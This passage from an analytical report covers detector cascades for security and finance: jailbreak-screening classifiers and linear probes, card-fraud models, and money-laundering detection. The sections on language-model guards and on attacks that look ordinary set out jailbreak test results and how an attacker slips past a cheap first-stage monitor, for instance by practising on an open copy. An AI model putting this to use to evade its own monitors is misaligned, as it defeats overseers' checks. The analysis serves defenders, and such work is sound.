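A cascade can also reduce false alarms. Suppose the billion events include 1,000 attacks, and the larger model catches 98% of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless events. Used alone, it would raise a million false alarms a day. If the first stage passes on a million events, including 950 of the attacks, the larger model raises only about 1,000 false alarms and catches 931 attacks. In practice it would probably do somewhat worse, because the harmless events that reach it already looked suspicious.

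It is hard for a cheap model to catch 95% of attacks while passing on only 0.1% of events. At SecJev's false-positive rates on new data, the second stage would cost between \$142,000 and \$326,000 a day. The defender could raise the score at which the first stage flags an event, but the first stage would then miss more attacks.

In the \$11,000 example, however, the first stage accounts for 91% of the cost. If it passed on 1% of events instead of 0.1%, the total would rise by only \$9,000, as long as the larger model doesn't reason at length. The defender can therefore afford to have the first stage flag events fairly readily, and should spend most of its effort on making that stage cheaper.

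### Guards for language models

AI companies face the same problem when they use classifiers to screen conversations with their models for *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. In Anthropic's first published version, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. They also raised the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more in a sample of 5,000.

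*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced both figures. The researchers compared four systems, all meant to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Testers tried to find jailbreaks that worked on most of eight forbidden questions.

| System | Computing, compared with the previous generation | Serious jailbreaks per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
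|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 1.87 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads request and reply together | 150% | 0.89 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 0.88 | 0.036% |
| Cascade that starts with a probe | 3.5% | 0.51 | 0.050% |

The percentages in the first column compare the guards with one another, not with the model they protect. If the previous generation cost about a quarter as much as its model, as the 2025 version did, the newest would add less than 1% to the model's cost. This estimate is rough because Anthropic changed both the guards and the models in between.

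In the two-stage cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second. It checked all traffic and passed on about 10%, so it accounted for about 77% of the total compute. Anthropic then replaced it with a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of numbers the guarded model has already produced while writing its reply. For a typical open model, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, whereas a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the system then combines their scores with nearly equal weight.

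This is strong evidence that a cascade can save a lot of computation without an obvious loss of security. The evidence that the newest system is safer than the others is weaker. Testers found one serious jailbreak in about 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate they would have expected three or four, but they would still have found one or none about 12% of the time by chance. Expert testers outside the main programme also found jailbreaks against the two-stage system that worked on every question, though only with substantial effort and automated tools. The low refusal rate is an average, and the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so biologists may meet more refusals than other users.

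A probe also needs access to the internals of the model the attacker is using. Anthropic has this access when someone misuses Claude through its service, but a bank has no access to a criminal's model, so it has to judge the payments it receives.

### Attacks that look ordinary

An attack must trigger both stages before the defender catches it. If the first stage flags a share $r_1$ of attacks and the second confirms a share $r_2$ of those, total recall is

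$$R = r_1 r_2.$$

If the first stage flags 95% of attacks and the larger model catches 98% of those, total recall is about 93%. A perfect second stage would raise it only to 95%, because the larger model checks only what the first stage flags. An attacker therefore needs to evade only the smaller model. If the first stage flags only 10% of attacks using a particular method, total recall for that method can't exceed 10%, however good the larger model is.

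Cheap models are also easy to practise against. Anyone can download Llama 3.1 8B, and Chen and colleagues have released SecJev with its training data, so if a defender used it unchanged, attackers could practise on an exact copy. The copy would be less useful if the defender trained the model further on private records, though Pelrine's wins against other people's Go programs suggest that practising on a similar system can be enough.

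One remedy is to send the larger model a random sample of the events that the first stage passed as harmless. In the example, checking 1% of them would cost another \$10,000 a day, or about \$210,000 if the model used 2,000 tokens of reasoning on each. It would also raise about 10,000 more false alarms a day, and paying people to review them may cost more than the computing. An attack that the first stage always misses would have about a 1% chance of being caught on each attempt, so an attacker who tried it 70 times would have a roughly even chance of being discovered. Sampling is therefore useful against a criminal who repeats one trick thousands of times, but it offers almost no protection against someone who needs to succeed only once.

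A defender can also run two different first stages and pass on anything that either flags. If each misses 5% of attacks independently, together they miss 0.25%, and total recall rises to about 98%. The second model costs another \$10,000 a day, plus up to \$1,000 for the extra events it passes on. If both models miss the same attacks, the second doesn't improve recall. Cunningham and colleagues found that scores from the probe and a classifier agreed less than scores from two classifiers. Combining the probe with one classifier also stopped more jailbreaks and cost less than combining the two classifiers. Two first stages that examine different kinds of evidence are therefore probably better than two language models reading the same log.

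The remaining remedy is to retrain the first stage often. The computing is cheap for a small model. Training Dream's 8-billion-parameter security model took 57 GPU-hours, which would cost \$285 at \$5 an hour. Finding and labelling new attacks costs more, as does checking that the new version still catches the old ones. Retraining also may not stop new attacks. It closed the known weakness in KataGo, but new attackers found variations on it. Random checks and retraining work best together, because the checks supply examples that the first stage missed.

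### Distilling large models into small ones

A defender can get many of its labels from a larger model. In *distillation*, a small model (the student) is trained to reproduce the answers of a large one (the teacher). Those answers can include probabilities as well as verdicts. If the teacher gives an email a 70% chance of being fraudulent, the student learns to answer 70%, which is more informative than a plain "yes".

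The saving comes from paying for the teacher's labelling only once. If GPT-6.2 Sol reads 100,000 events of 500 tokens each and writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning about each one, the labelling costs about \$2,100. The student can then process a billion events a day at its own low price.

Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on probabilities from a classifier built on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model than the one in the cascade's second stage, but plain yes-or-no labels gave similar results. Levi and colleagues trained IBM's CyberPal models on answers that a 120-billion-parameter general model had rewritten. They mixed long, reasoned answers with short, direct ones and marked which kind each request called for, so the finished models can answer routine questions quickly and take longer over difficult ones.

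They also favour small models that a company can run on its own machines, because of privacy rules and refusals like those Hugging Face met. Defenders who want a distilled model will increasingly have to start from an open one, since OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning service, which no longer accepts new users.

A student model learns its teacher's labelling mistakes. If the teacher is also the second stage of the cascade, random checks will not reveal those mistakes. The student may also miss attacks unlike its training examples, even when the teacher would have detected them. A defender can reduce the first problem by using a different model for the random checks, and the second by adding unusual attacks to the training examples.

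### Are small models enough for most agent work?

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim in their position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*. They argue that most of the tasks agents give a language model are repetitive and narrow, such as filling in a form or calling a tool. Small models, by which they mean roughly those under 10 billion parameters, can do these tasks after fine-tuning, and an agent can call a large model for the rest. They estimate that running a 7-billion-parameter model costs a tenth to a thirtieth as much as running one with 70 to 175 billion.

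NVIDIA, which publishes the paper on its research site, has a commercial interest in the subject. It sells chips and software for running models of all sizes, and two of the small models that Belcak and colleagues praise are its own. This interest doesn't clearly favour small models over large ones, because large data centres buy NVIDIA's chips too, and the paper states that the views are the authors' own. NVIDIA's interest is still a reason to look for independent measurements, and the paper has none for its central claim. Belcak and colleagues looked at how three open-source agents use language models and estimated that small models could handle about 40%, 60% and 70% of their requests. They did not test these estimates by replacing the models.

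Belcak and colleagues take one economic objection seriously and say it is still unresolved. A provider that serves many customers can keep its machines busy, while a company that runs its own small model may leave them idle. If the machines are busy only a tenth of the time, each answer costs ten times as much as it would at full use, which cancels the lower end of the claimed saving. A bank or network operator with a steady stream of events should be able to keep its machines busy, but a small firm may do better to rent from a provider.

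Another objection is that large models understand language better even on narrow tasks. Belcak and colleagues reply that an agent can break a complex job into steps so simple that the difference hardly matters. That seems reasonable when the agent's user wants it to succeed, but a defensive agent reads material written by attackers, who can hide an attack by spreading it across steps that each look simple. The estimated shares are also averages over ordinary requests. If a small model handles 70% of a defensive agent's requests well, an attacker will look for weaknesses in the other 30%.

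## Does fraud detection keep up with criminals who adapt?

Criminals have been looking for weaknesses in banks' payment filters since the 1990s, which probably makes card fraud the longest-running contest between specialised machine learning and people who adapt to it. It is also better documented than most cyber attacks, because banks count what criminals steal.

### From payment to label

When somebody pays by card, the bank's system collects facts about the payment. Some describe the payment itself, such as the amount, the shop and the country. Others describe the device or compare the payment with the card's history, such as the number of payments in the past hour. A model uses these facts to calculate a score. While the customer waits, the system applies a set of rules to the score to approve the payment, block it or ask the customer for more proof.

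The usual model is a set of *boosted trees*. Each tree applies a short series of yes-or-no tests, such as whether the phone is new and whether the amount is over £200, and each new tree corrects some of the earlier trees' errors. Many companies add a *graph model*, which links accounts that share a device, card or address. A payment may look ordinary until the graph links the phone to twelve other people's cards.

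The bank finds out much later whether it decided correctly. A cardholder may notice a strange payment on a statement and dispute it, and the bank may then take the money back from the shop (a *chargeback*). Card networks commonly allow about 120 days for this. Until the dispute arrives, the bank's records show an undetected fraud as a legitimate payment, so the newest training data are the least reliable.

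### What rarity does to a detector

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, of which 1,000 are fraudulent, and its detector has 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. The detector flags 900 of the frauds, but also 9,990 of the 999,000 honest payments. Only 900 of its 10,890 alerts are real, a precision of about 8%. In general, if a share $\pi$ of payments is fraudulent, recall is $R$ and the false-positive rate is $F$,

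$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Real fraud is rarer than in this example. According to the European Banking Authority and European Central Bank's *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, about 17 million of the 111 billion payments made with European cards in 2024 were fraudulent. At that rate, about 154 in a million, the same detector's precision would be 1.4%. For credit transfers, which move money directly between bank accounts, the rate was about 20 in a million, and precision would be about 0.2%.

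A detector with low precision can still save more money than it costs. The average fraudulent card payment in the European data was €76. If stopping a legitimate payment costs the bank €5 in staff time and lost business (an invented figure), the detector in the first example prevents about €68,000 of fraud and costs about €50,000. With 154 frauds per million payments, it prevents about €10,500 of fraud for the same cost. To avoid that loss, the bank has to flag far fewer payments and let more fraud through.

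### Old labels and missing labels

*Concept drift* is change over time in the patterns that a detector learned from past data. If more customers start shopping abroad, the mix of payments changes, but the detector may still judge each one correctly. It has a bigger problem when the same pattern of payments starts to mean something different. For instance, a few small supermarket purchases before a large one may have suggested an honest customer until criminals learned to make small purchases first.

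Slow labels give criminals time to profit from each new trick. If disputes take 45 days to arrive and the bank retrains its model every week, a trick that the old model misses will work for about seven weeks. Investigators can shorten this period by labelling suspicious payments by hand, but they won't check payments that raise no suspicion.

Blocked payments create a different problem, because nobody disputes a payment that never went through. Suppose the detector wrongly blocks every payment to a new delivery company. If the bank records those payments as fraud, the next model will learn the mistake. If the bank leaves them out, the next model will have no examples of honest payments to that company. Some customers complain or confirm the purchase, which tells the bank the payment was honest, but many use another card instead.

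One remedy is to let through a random 1% of the payments that the model wants to block, and to count each of them 100 times in training to make up for the other 99. In the example with 10,890 alerts, the bank would release about 109 payments, of which about nine would be frauds costing less than €700 in total. That cost is low for card payments, but the method is harder to justify for transfers, where a single fraud might take somebody's savings.

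### A model of people who game a filter

Concept drift describes the change without explaining why criminals choose one trick over another. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, treat the choice as a game between a "Jury" and a "Contestant". The Jury first announces a rule $f$, which gives 1 to the cases it accepts and −1 to the cases it rejects. A Contestant whose true features are $x$ can then pay a cost $c(x,y)$ to show the Jury features $y$ instead, and chooses

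$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{y}\,\bigl[f(y) - c(x,y)\bigr].$$

The Jury wants the rule whose answers are most often correct after the Contestants have made this choice.

Suppose past frauds came almost entirely from accounts less than 30 days old, so a bank blocks large payments from those accounts. A criminal gains £200 from each approved payment and spends £2 a day keeping a new account looking ordinary. The criminal can wait 30 days and still profit, and would profit even after 99. To deter the criminal, the bank has to require more than 100 days, which also blocks large payments from every honest customer with a newer account. A rule that fits past data perfectly can therefore fail once criminals respond to it, and tightening it enough to stop them can block many more honest customers' payments.

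When the cost of changing features has a simple enough form, as it does here, the Jury can compute a nearly optimal rule efficiently. For general costs, Hardt and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even if the Jury knows the truth about everyone, so no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the result to the easier goal of finding a rule that no small change would improve. These are worst-case results, so a bank may still find a good filter, but it has no guarantee of finding the best one.

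In the model, criminals know the rule, whereas real ones have to work it out by testing stolen cards. But the model is right that getting past a filter costs criminals money, as it does in British card fraud. The average loss per case fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the banks' trade body, which credits extra security checks for the fall. The number of cases rose from 1.8 million in 2016 to 3.8 million in 2025, so criminals needed about twice as many cases to steal almost as much in total.

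### Models trained on billions of payments

Payment companies have recently begun to train much larger models on payment histories, much as others train language models on text. The model first learns to predict how customers behave, which requires no fraud labels, and the company then fine-tunes it on known frauds. This should reduce the harm from late labels, though fine-tuning still needs some labels.

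Payment companies claim large gains. Stripe said in 2025 that its model had raised the share of card-testing attacks it detected on large businesses from 59% to 97%. In these attacks, criminals try out stolen card numbers. Mastercard said in 2024 that generative AI had improved its detection by 20% on average and by up to 300% in some cases. *TREASURE* (Yeh and Saini, 2025), a paper from Visa, reports that a new model improved the detection of abnormal behaviour by 111% over the systems then in use. That could mean a detection rate that rose from 5% to about 11%, or from 40% to 84%.

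*CADENCE* (2026) describes a Visa model trained on six billion card transactions and PRAGMA, a model from the digital bank Revolut trained on 24 billion events in the accounts of 26 million people. Adding a pretrained language model to PRAGMA, or making PRAGMA a hundred times larger, made almost no difference to how well it predicted whether a subscription payment would recur. This suggests that knowledge of language helps little in interpreting payment records, though the task was not fraud detection.

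The most informative test comes from Ant International, a payment company based in Singapore. In *Antom 3-in-1 Transformer*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) randomly divided real payments among regularly retrained boosted trees, an older neural network and a new model with 7 billion parameters. The new model combines payment histories, the usual row of facts about each payment and a graph of users. For eight weeks the models scored card payments without intervening, so the researchers could see which ones turned out to be fraudulent. For the next ten weeks each model selected 0.5% of its payments for intervention.

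| Model | Frauds among its top 0.5% of scores | Chargebacks by value when it made the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees | 7.4% | baseline |
| Older neural network | 16.5% | 13% lower |
| New model | 29.8% | 28% lower |

The new model caught four times as many frauds as the boosted trees but still missed most of them, and losses fell by only about a quarter. That is consistent with the share of frauds missed, which fell by 24%, from 92.6% to 70.2%. If 1,000 payments in a million were fraudulent, the new model's 5,000 interventions would stop about 298 frauds, a precision of 6%. Han and colleagues report a larger fall in losses, of 38%, across all of the company's businesses in the test.

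Random assignment makes this much better evidence than a comparison with last year's figures. But Ant ran the test on its own product, and the new model differed from the boosted trees in size, design and pretraining, and probably in the information it received. The researchers also stopped counting disputes 11 days after the last payment, so they missed many late ones. Missing those disputes shouldn't favour any of the three models unless one is worse at detecting the kinds of fraud that take longest to discover.

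Pretraining helped most where known frauds were scarce, as it did with Python code. Ant's AlipayHK business had only 732 frauds in its training data. After fine-tuning on a tenth of the labels, the pretrained model caught 28% of frauds within the top 0.5% of its risk ranking, while the same design trained from scratch on all the labels caught 10%. Payment histories from other merchants also helped. For one group of merchants, with a tenth of the labels, histories from a different marketplace worked better than the group's own, probably because they were much longer. Broader training data therefore helped fraud detection, though in these experiments all of it was payment data.

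Outsiders can rarely check such results because they can't get the payment records. On a public set of 24 million artificial card payments, Han and colleagues' model caught 83% of frauds in the 0.5% of payments it ranked most suspicious, and PRAGMA caught 72%. Han and colleagues' model caught 30% on real payments, which suggests that the artificial ones are far too easy. The comparison with PRAGMA also leaves out boosted trees and general language models.

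The best independent evidence concerns ordinary tables of data. Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux (2022), in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on typical tabular data?*, compared tree-based and deep learning models on 45 datasets, with about 10,000 training examples each, and found that the trees usually performed better. A small bank with few known frauds and no access to a pretrained model may therefore do best with boosted trees.

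### Did better controls reduce fraud or move it?

British card fraud has fallen relative to spending. According to UK Finance, criminals took 8.4p of every £100 spent on cards in 2016 and 5.7p in 2025. Detection explains only part of the decline. Losses to counterfeit cards fell from £36.9 million to £4.7 million over the same period, mainly because more countries adopted chip cards. UK Finance also says banks stopped 70p of every £1 of attempted unauthorised fraud in 2025, but that figure depends on the banks' own judgement of which blocked payments were fraudulent.

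European rules also require *strong customer authentication*, meaning two different kinds of proof, such as a password and a code sent to a phone. Card payments within Europe that skipped this check had twice the fraud rate of those that used it. This gap could understate the check's benefit, because banks may skip it for payments they judge safe. It could also overstate the benefit, because criminals seek out payments that skip the check, so some of the fraud may have moved there from payments that use it.

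Criminals have got around the codes too, by tricking customers into reading them out or by carrying out a *SIM swap*, in which a phone company moves the victim's number to the criminal's phone. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Fraud Cases Hit Record High* reports that British SIM-swap cases rose by 402% in the first half of 2026, to 4,109. But losses from remote card purchases fell by 10% in the same months, after banks had warned customers not to share codes, according to The Paypers' *UK Finance*.

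In an authorised scam, the criminal persuades the victim to send the money. The real customer makes the payment on their usual phone with the correct password, so most signs of a stolen card are missing. UK Finance publishes figures that compare losses from the two kinds of fraud.

| Year | Unauthorised fraud | Authorised scams |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £784m | £421m |
| 2021 | £730m | £583m |
| 2022 | £727m | £485m |
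| 2023 | £709m | £460m |
| 2024 | £744m | £484m |
| 2025 | £703m | £576m |

In the first half of 2026, authorised losses rose another 22% from a year earlier, to £316 million, while unauthorised losses fell 2%. UK Finance says better authentication and detection are pushing criminals towards scams. It has an interest in this explanation because it wants technology and telephone companies to help pay for prevention.

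The table only moderately supports the explanation that criminals are switching between unauthorised and authorised fraud. If they were simply switching, one type of loss should rise when the other falls, but this happened in only two of the five yearly changes. In 2025 authorised losses rose by £92 million, more than twice the £41 million fall in unauthorised losses, and card losses hardly changed. Criminals also don't seem to have given up on unauthorised fraud. Attempts, including both the fraud that succeeded and the fraud that banks say they stopped, rose from about £2.26 billion in 2024 to about £2.38 billion in 2025.

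The changing mix of scams is better evidence of displacement. In some scams, the victim means to pay a real solicitor or builder but receives false account details. Banks now check whether the payee's name matches the account, and these scams' share of authorised losses fell from over half in 2020 to under a quarter in 2025. In others, the victim pays the person they intended to pay, but for an investment or a puppy that doesn't exist, so a name check doesn't help. Losses of this kind rose by 35% in 2025, to £437 million. That rise may overstate how much crime increased in 2025, because some of these scams began years earlier and rules that took effect in October 2024 require banks to reimburse many victims, which gives people more reason to report them.

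The pattern is similar in the rest of Europe. Payment fraud rose by €602 million in 2024, to €4.2 billion. Scams in which criminals manipulated the payer grew from 65% to 74% of fraudulent credit transfers by value, which implies that they account for roughly €500 million of the increase. Card fraud rose by only 4%. Cyprus Mail's *Card fraud drives surge in Cyprus payment scams* (2026) reports that euro-area card fraud fell by 8% in the first half of 2025, while credit-transfer fraud rose by 19%. In the second half, credit-transfer fraud rose by about 15% and card fraud fell slightly, according to Cyprus Mail's *Payment fraud losses rise to €3.7m* (2026).

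However, the Bank of Italy found that fraud on instant transfers fell by 38% between the first and second halves of 2025, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Euro-area banks had to start checking payees' names that October. The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that the checks caused the fall.

Controls appear to have made card fraud less rewarding, and scams seem to have grown partly because criminals switched to them and partly for unrelated reasons. The industry may come close to outmatching its attackers on cards, because it holds losses to a few pence in every £100 and can afford the defence, but not on authorised scams. European customers bore about 85% of the losses from fraudulent credit transfers in 2024, compared with 38% for cards, so banks there have had less financial reason to improve their defences against transfer fraud.

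### Criminals' use of general AI

Banks and their trade bodies often blame AI for the growth in scams, but they rarely measure how often criminals use it. According to The Paypers' *EPC 2026 fraud report*, the European Payments Council says that AI lets criminals personalise messages and impersonate people on an industrial scale. LBC's *£576.4m lost to authorised push payment scams in 2025* (2026) quotes UK Finance's Ruth Ray as saying that AI "lowers the barrier to entry". In a Barclays poll, 78% of British adults thought that AI had made scams more convincing. None of this evidence shows how many scams involved AI, or whether those scams led to larger losses.

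The available counts are hard to interpret. BioCatch, which sells fraud detection, recorded a 62% rise in scam attempts at nine British financial institutions in 2025, but that figure includes attempts made without AI. Cifas, which runs Britain's national fraud database, warned of growing concern about AI-made documents and identities, yet reports of false identities fell by 35% in the first half of 2026. Criminals may be using fewer false identities, or the fakes may have become good enough to escape detection.

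Experiments give firmer evidence of how AI could help criminals. In 2024 Fred Heiding and colleagues sent test phishing emails to 101 volunteers. An AI system that had researched its targets got 54% of them to click a link, the same share as human experts, compared with 12% for a generic email. Clicking a link is a much smaller step than transferring one's savings, but the AI system did the work of a skilled person at much lower cost. That saving matters most in investment and romance scams, where a criminal may have to keep up a conversation for months.

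A payment model has no data on the conversation between a scammer and a victim. About two-thirds of Britain's authorised scams in 2025 began online and another 17% began through phone networks, so other companies hold most of the early evidence. When UK Finance shared intelligence with a large online platform, the platform detected 30% more fraudulent adverts. Mobile networks have also begun sending banks real-time signals of possible scams. With such data, a fraud detector has some chance of flagging a payment that the real customer has been tricked into making.

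## Why is money laundering harder to detect than payment fraud?

A scammer who has tricked somebody into sending £12,000 still has to hide where the money came from, which is called *money laundering*. *Project Aurora* (2023), a report from the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, describes three usual stages. Criminals put the money into the financial system, move it through layers of accounts or other assets, and then spend or invest it as if they had earned it. Many of the accounts in the middle stage belong to *money mules*, people who pass on money for somebody else, sometimes without realising that it is illegal.

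A single laundering payment contains little that a detector can use as evidence. The money mule uses a real account and the right password, and both the sender and the receiver want the payment to go through.

### From alert to report

Banks have to look for laundering and report it. Their monitoring systems have traditionally been sets of fixed rules. A rule might raise an alert when a customer makes several cash deposits just under the amount that the bank must report automatically (\$10,000 in the United States). An analyst then studies the customer's history and may ask for an explanation. If the analyst is still suspicious, the bank files a *suspicious activity report* with a government agency, which makes it available to investigators. The bank may also close the account.

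Few money-laundering alerts lead to any follow-up by investigators. *Getting to Effectiveness* presents a survey by the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks. In 2017 the banks surveyed reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed just over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept count, investigators followed up a median of 4% of reports. If that rate held at all the banks surveyed, roughly one alert in 600 led to a follow-up.

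That ratio understates the reports' value, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that over 72% of the staff it surveyed at six federal agencies had used banks' reports in investigations. *28.7 Million Reports, 275 Investigations* (Anthony, 2026) estimates that a year of American bank reports, most of them routine reports of cash payments, started only about 275 criminal investigations at the tax authority. But Anthony seems to have averaged two percentages, the 11.7% of investigations that began with a suspicious activity report and the 9.2% that began with a cash report. If the two groups don't overlap, he should have added them, which gives about 550. The estimate also leaves out investigations at every other agency.

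Neither banks nor law enforcement can say how often the reports were right. According to GAO's *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022), American law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how a report affected a case, so banks get no comprehensive feedback. The Justice Department has since acted on GAO's recommendations and published more statistics. Treliant's *Action Needed to Improve DOJ Statistics on Use of Reports*, a consultancy's summary of GAO's work, notes that Canada, Britain and Australia had no comprehensive statistics linking reports to legal outcomes either. Even good national statistics would not be enough to train a detector, because training requires data on whether particular customers were laundering money.

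### Learning what analysts report

Card-fraud labels arrive late, but they come from cardholders, who know whether they made the payment. In money laundering, nobody disputes a payment between two money mules. The victim of the original scam can report the first transfer but can't see where the money went next.

Banks therefore train their models on their own decisions. Google sells a laundering detector called AML AI (for "anti-money laundering"), which it developed with the bank HSBC. According to Google Cloud's *Lifecycle of a risk case*, the system learns from the bank's records of whether each past investigation led to a suspicious activity report or a decision to drop the customer. If it led to neither, the system treats the risk as too low to have justified them.

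Suppose a share $c$ of some type of account really launders money. Analysts investigate and report a share $a$ of the launderers and a share $b$ of the honest customers. A model trained on those reports learns to predict

$$r = c\,a + (1-c)\,b,$$

although the bank wants to know $c$. The difference can be large, as in this invented example.

| | Shops that take a lot of cash | Students' accounts |
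|---|---|---|
| Accounts that launder money ($c$) | 1% | 5% |
| Launderers reported ($a$) | 50% | 10% |
| Honest customers reported ($b$) | 5% | 0.1% |
| All accounts reported ($r$) | 5.45% | 0.6% |

The students' accounts are five times as likely as the shops' to be used for money laundering, but the model will rate the shops as about nine times riskier, at 5.45% compared with 0.6% for the students. A more capable model would only estimate those two percentages more precisely.

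Banks have an incentive to report honest customers. In *Modernizing the BSA for Financial Crime in the 21st Century*, testimony to Congress for the Bank Policy Institute, Court (2026) says that penalties for missed reports encourage banks to report too much, and that supervisors' demands lead them to drop customers. The institute wants lighter regulation, but the law firm Adams & Reese, in *SAR quality over quantity*, also describes many reports based on cash use or on unusual but lawful behaviour. A model trained on banks' decisions to report or drop customers will learn their caution as well as their knowledge of crime.

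The labels also change with the rules. In October 2025 the American agency that receives the reports told banks that cash payments near the reporting threshold don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report. A model trained on earlier reports may keep flagging those payments. The agency also said banks don't have to document decisions not to file. This saves work but may leave developers with fewer explanations of why an analyst cleared somebody.

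Google's system can record "exploratory" alerts, which a bank raises to improve its data rather than because an account looks risky. These alerts lead analysts to examine accounts they would otherwise have ignored, but the analysts can still miss laundering. If a bank investigates 10,000 random accounts, 100 of which are used to launder money, and its analysts recognise 30, the other 70 go into the training data as honest customers.

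Money launderers get better feedback than banks do. They can see whether the money arrives or a bank freezes it, and they can try another route after a freeze. An AI agent running hundreds of mule accounts could compare routes systematically, while the banks never learn which of the successful transfers were criminal.

### HSBC's results

HSBC began using the system in Britain in 2021 and in Mexico and Singapore in 2022, according to Celent's *HSBC*. The results are the companies' own claims. HSBC's *Harnessing the power of AI to fight financial crime* says that the bank checks about 980 million transactions a month and now finds two to four times as much financial crime, with 60% fewer false positives. An account published by Google Cloud says that the bank found twice as much in commercial banking and almost four times as much in retail banking, and that alerts fell by 60%.

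If HSBC had started from one report for every 25 alerts, as in the American survey, 1,000 alerts would have produced 40 reports. With the new system, 400 alerts would produce between 80 and 160 reports. Analysts would spend far less time on false leads, which is a benefit even if the number of criminals caught stayed the same.

However, "financial crime" here seems to mean reports filed. In *How Google AI tech helped HSBC revolutionize its AML system* (O'Donogue, 2025), HSBC's head of financial crime risk models describes the gain as more than twice as many suspicious activity reports. The bank therefore judges the model by the same kind of decision the model learned from. The increase suggests the old rules missed many accounts that HSBC's analysts would have reported, but it doesn't show how many of those accounts belonged to criminals, or how many launderers the analysts still don't recognise.

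Google Cloud's *AML AI overview* describes two other limits. The system scores customers once a month and uses only the data the bank provides. No scheme in Aurora's simulations lasts longer than 14 days, so a similar one could end before the system next scores the customer.

### Agents that review alerts

Banks now hope to use language-model agents in investigations. HSBC (2026) announced in June that it would work with Google on generative and agentic AI against financial crime, and that it expects to intervene twice as fast when it detects a risk. It has not yet reported results.

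An agent that collects records and drafts suspicious activity reports could save a lot of work, though estimates of how long each report takes differ widely. According to Banking Exchange's *FinCEN Underestimates Time Required to File Suspicious Activity Report*, a Bank Policy Institute survey found an average of 21.41 hours per report, while FinCEN estimates 1.98.

Making suspicious activity reports (SARs) cheaper may not make them better. Thomson Reuters Institute's *More SARs, not better ones*, published in April 2026, expects AI agents to increase the number of reports dramatically, even though more filings have not meant better intelligence. Banks also have an incentive to file more as reports get cheaper. Suppose a bank faces a £1 million penalty if it fails to report a customer whom the authorities later find to be a criminal. If a report costs £1,000 to prepare, the bank should file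 whenever the chance of that penalty exceeds 0.1%. If an agent cuts the cost to £50, the threshold falls to 0.005%. The extra reports would then become training data for the next model.

Testing an agent is difficult for the same reason that training a detector is. A bank can measure how often the agent agrees with its analysts on old alerts, but an agent that always agreed would repeat every mistake the analysts made.

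### Following money through several accounts

Even with better labels, each bank would have only part of the evidence. Suppose account A receives the £12,000 from the scam and sends £4,000 each to B, C and D. Each of them keeps £100 as a fee and sends £3,900 to E, which ends up with £11,700. Each of the five accounts is at a different bank.

| Who is looking | Payments visible, out of six | What they look like |
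|---|---|---|
| A's bank | 3 | A customer pays three people |
| B's, C's or D's bank | 2 | A customer receives £4,000 and soon sends £3,900 |
| E's bank | 3 | A customer receives money from three people |
| The payment system | 6 | Money leaves one account and gathers in another |

Graph methods represent each account as a point and each payment as a line between two points. A *graph neural network*, the most common kind of graph model in recent research, might examine E in four steps.

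1. It describes each account with a list of numbers, such as the money that came in, the money that went out and how long it stayed.
2. It combines each account's list with those of the accounts that paid it. E's list now reflects the fact that its three payers passed on nearly everything they had just received.
3. It repeats the second step, which brings information about A into E's list.
4. It turns the final list into a risk score. During training, it adjusts its calculations so that known launderers get high scores.

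The third step matters because a landlord can look like E after the second. Three tenants may pay rent soon after payday, but their wages probably come from three employers. A basic graph network may detect that each of E's payers got money from an account like A, but not that it was the same account every time. Developers can help by adding a count of the different accounts two payments back, which is one for E and three for the landlord.

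E's bank can't calculate that count, because it doesn't know who paid B, C and D. A stronger model might detect subtler signs in E's behaviour, but it can't reconstruct payments that are missing from its data.

### What pooled data added in simulations

Aurora tested how much it would help to see payments across more institutions and countries. It simulated two months of payments among 155,250 people and businesses who used 29 financial institutions in six countries, and added schemes that split money and gathered it again. It then gave the same types of model the payments from one institution, one country, or the whole simulation.

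Fixed rules at single institutions found at most 25% of the launderers, while a graph neural network with the full cross-border view found about 80%. Part of the improvement came from the model, since it reduced false positives by about 40% even at single institutions and by about 75% with a national view.

But the team chose complex schemes because they were ideal for demonstrating the project's objectives, and assumed that criminals' methods stayed the same and no data were missing. These choices probably exaggerate the benefit of pooling. The simulation also labelled every launderer correctly, which removed the feedback problem.

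*Project Hertha* (2025), by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, gives a more cautious estimate. It simulated a year of payments in one country, with 1.8 million accounts, 308 million transactions and eight banks. The simulation included 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, three of which the researchers kept out of the training data. Each bank had its own customers' details and all those customers' payments. The payment system had data on transfers between all the banks, but only the time, amount and purpose of each transfer, with codes in place of names.

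Each detector flagged the riskiest 1% of accounts. The table gives the share of illicit accounts it found.

| Detector | Known scheme types | New scheme types | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks alone | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Payment system alone | 48% | 31% | 39% |
| Banks using the payment system's score | 57% | 41% | 49% |

About 1% of accounts were illicit, and about the same share were flagged, so these figures are also roughly the detectors' precision. Even with the best arrangement, about half of the flagged accounts were not illicit.

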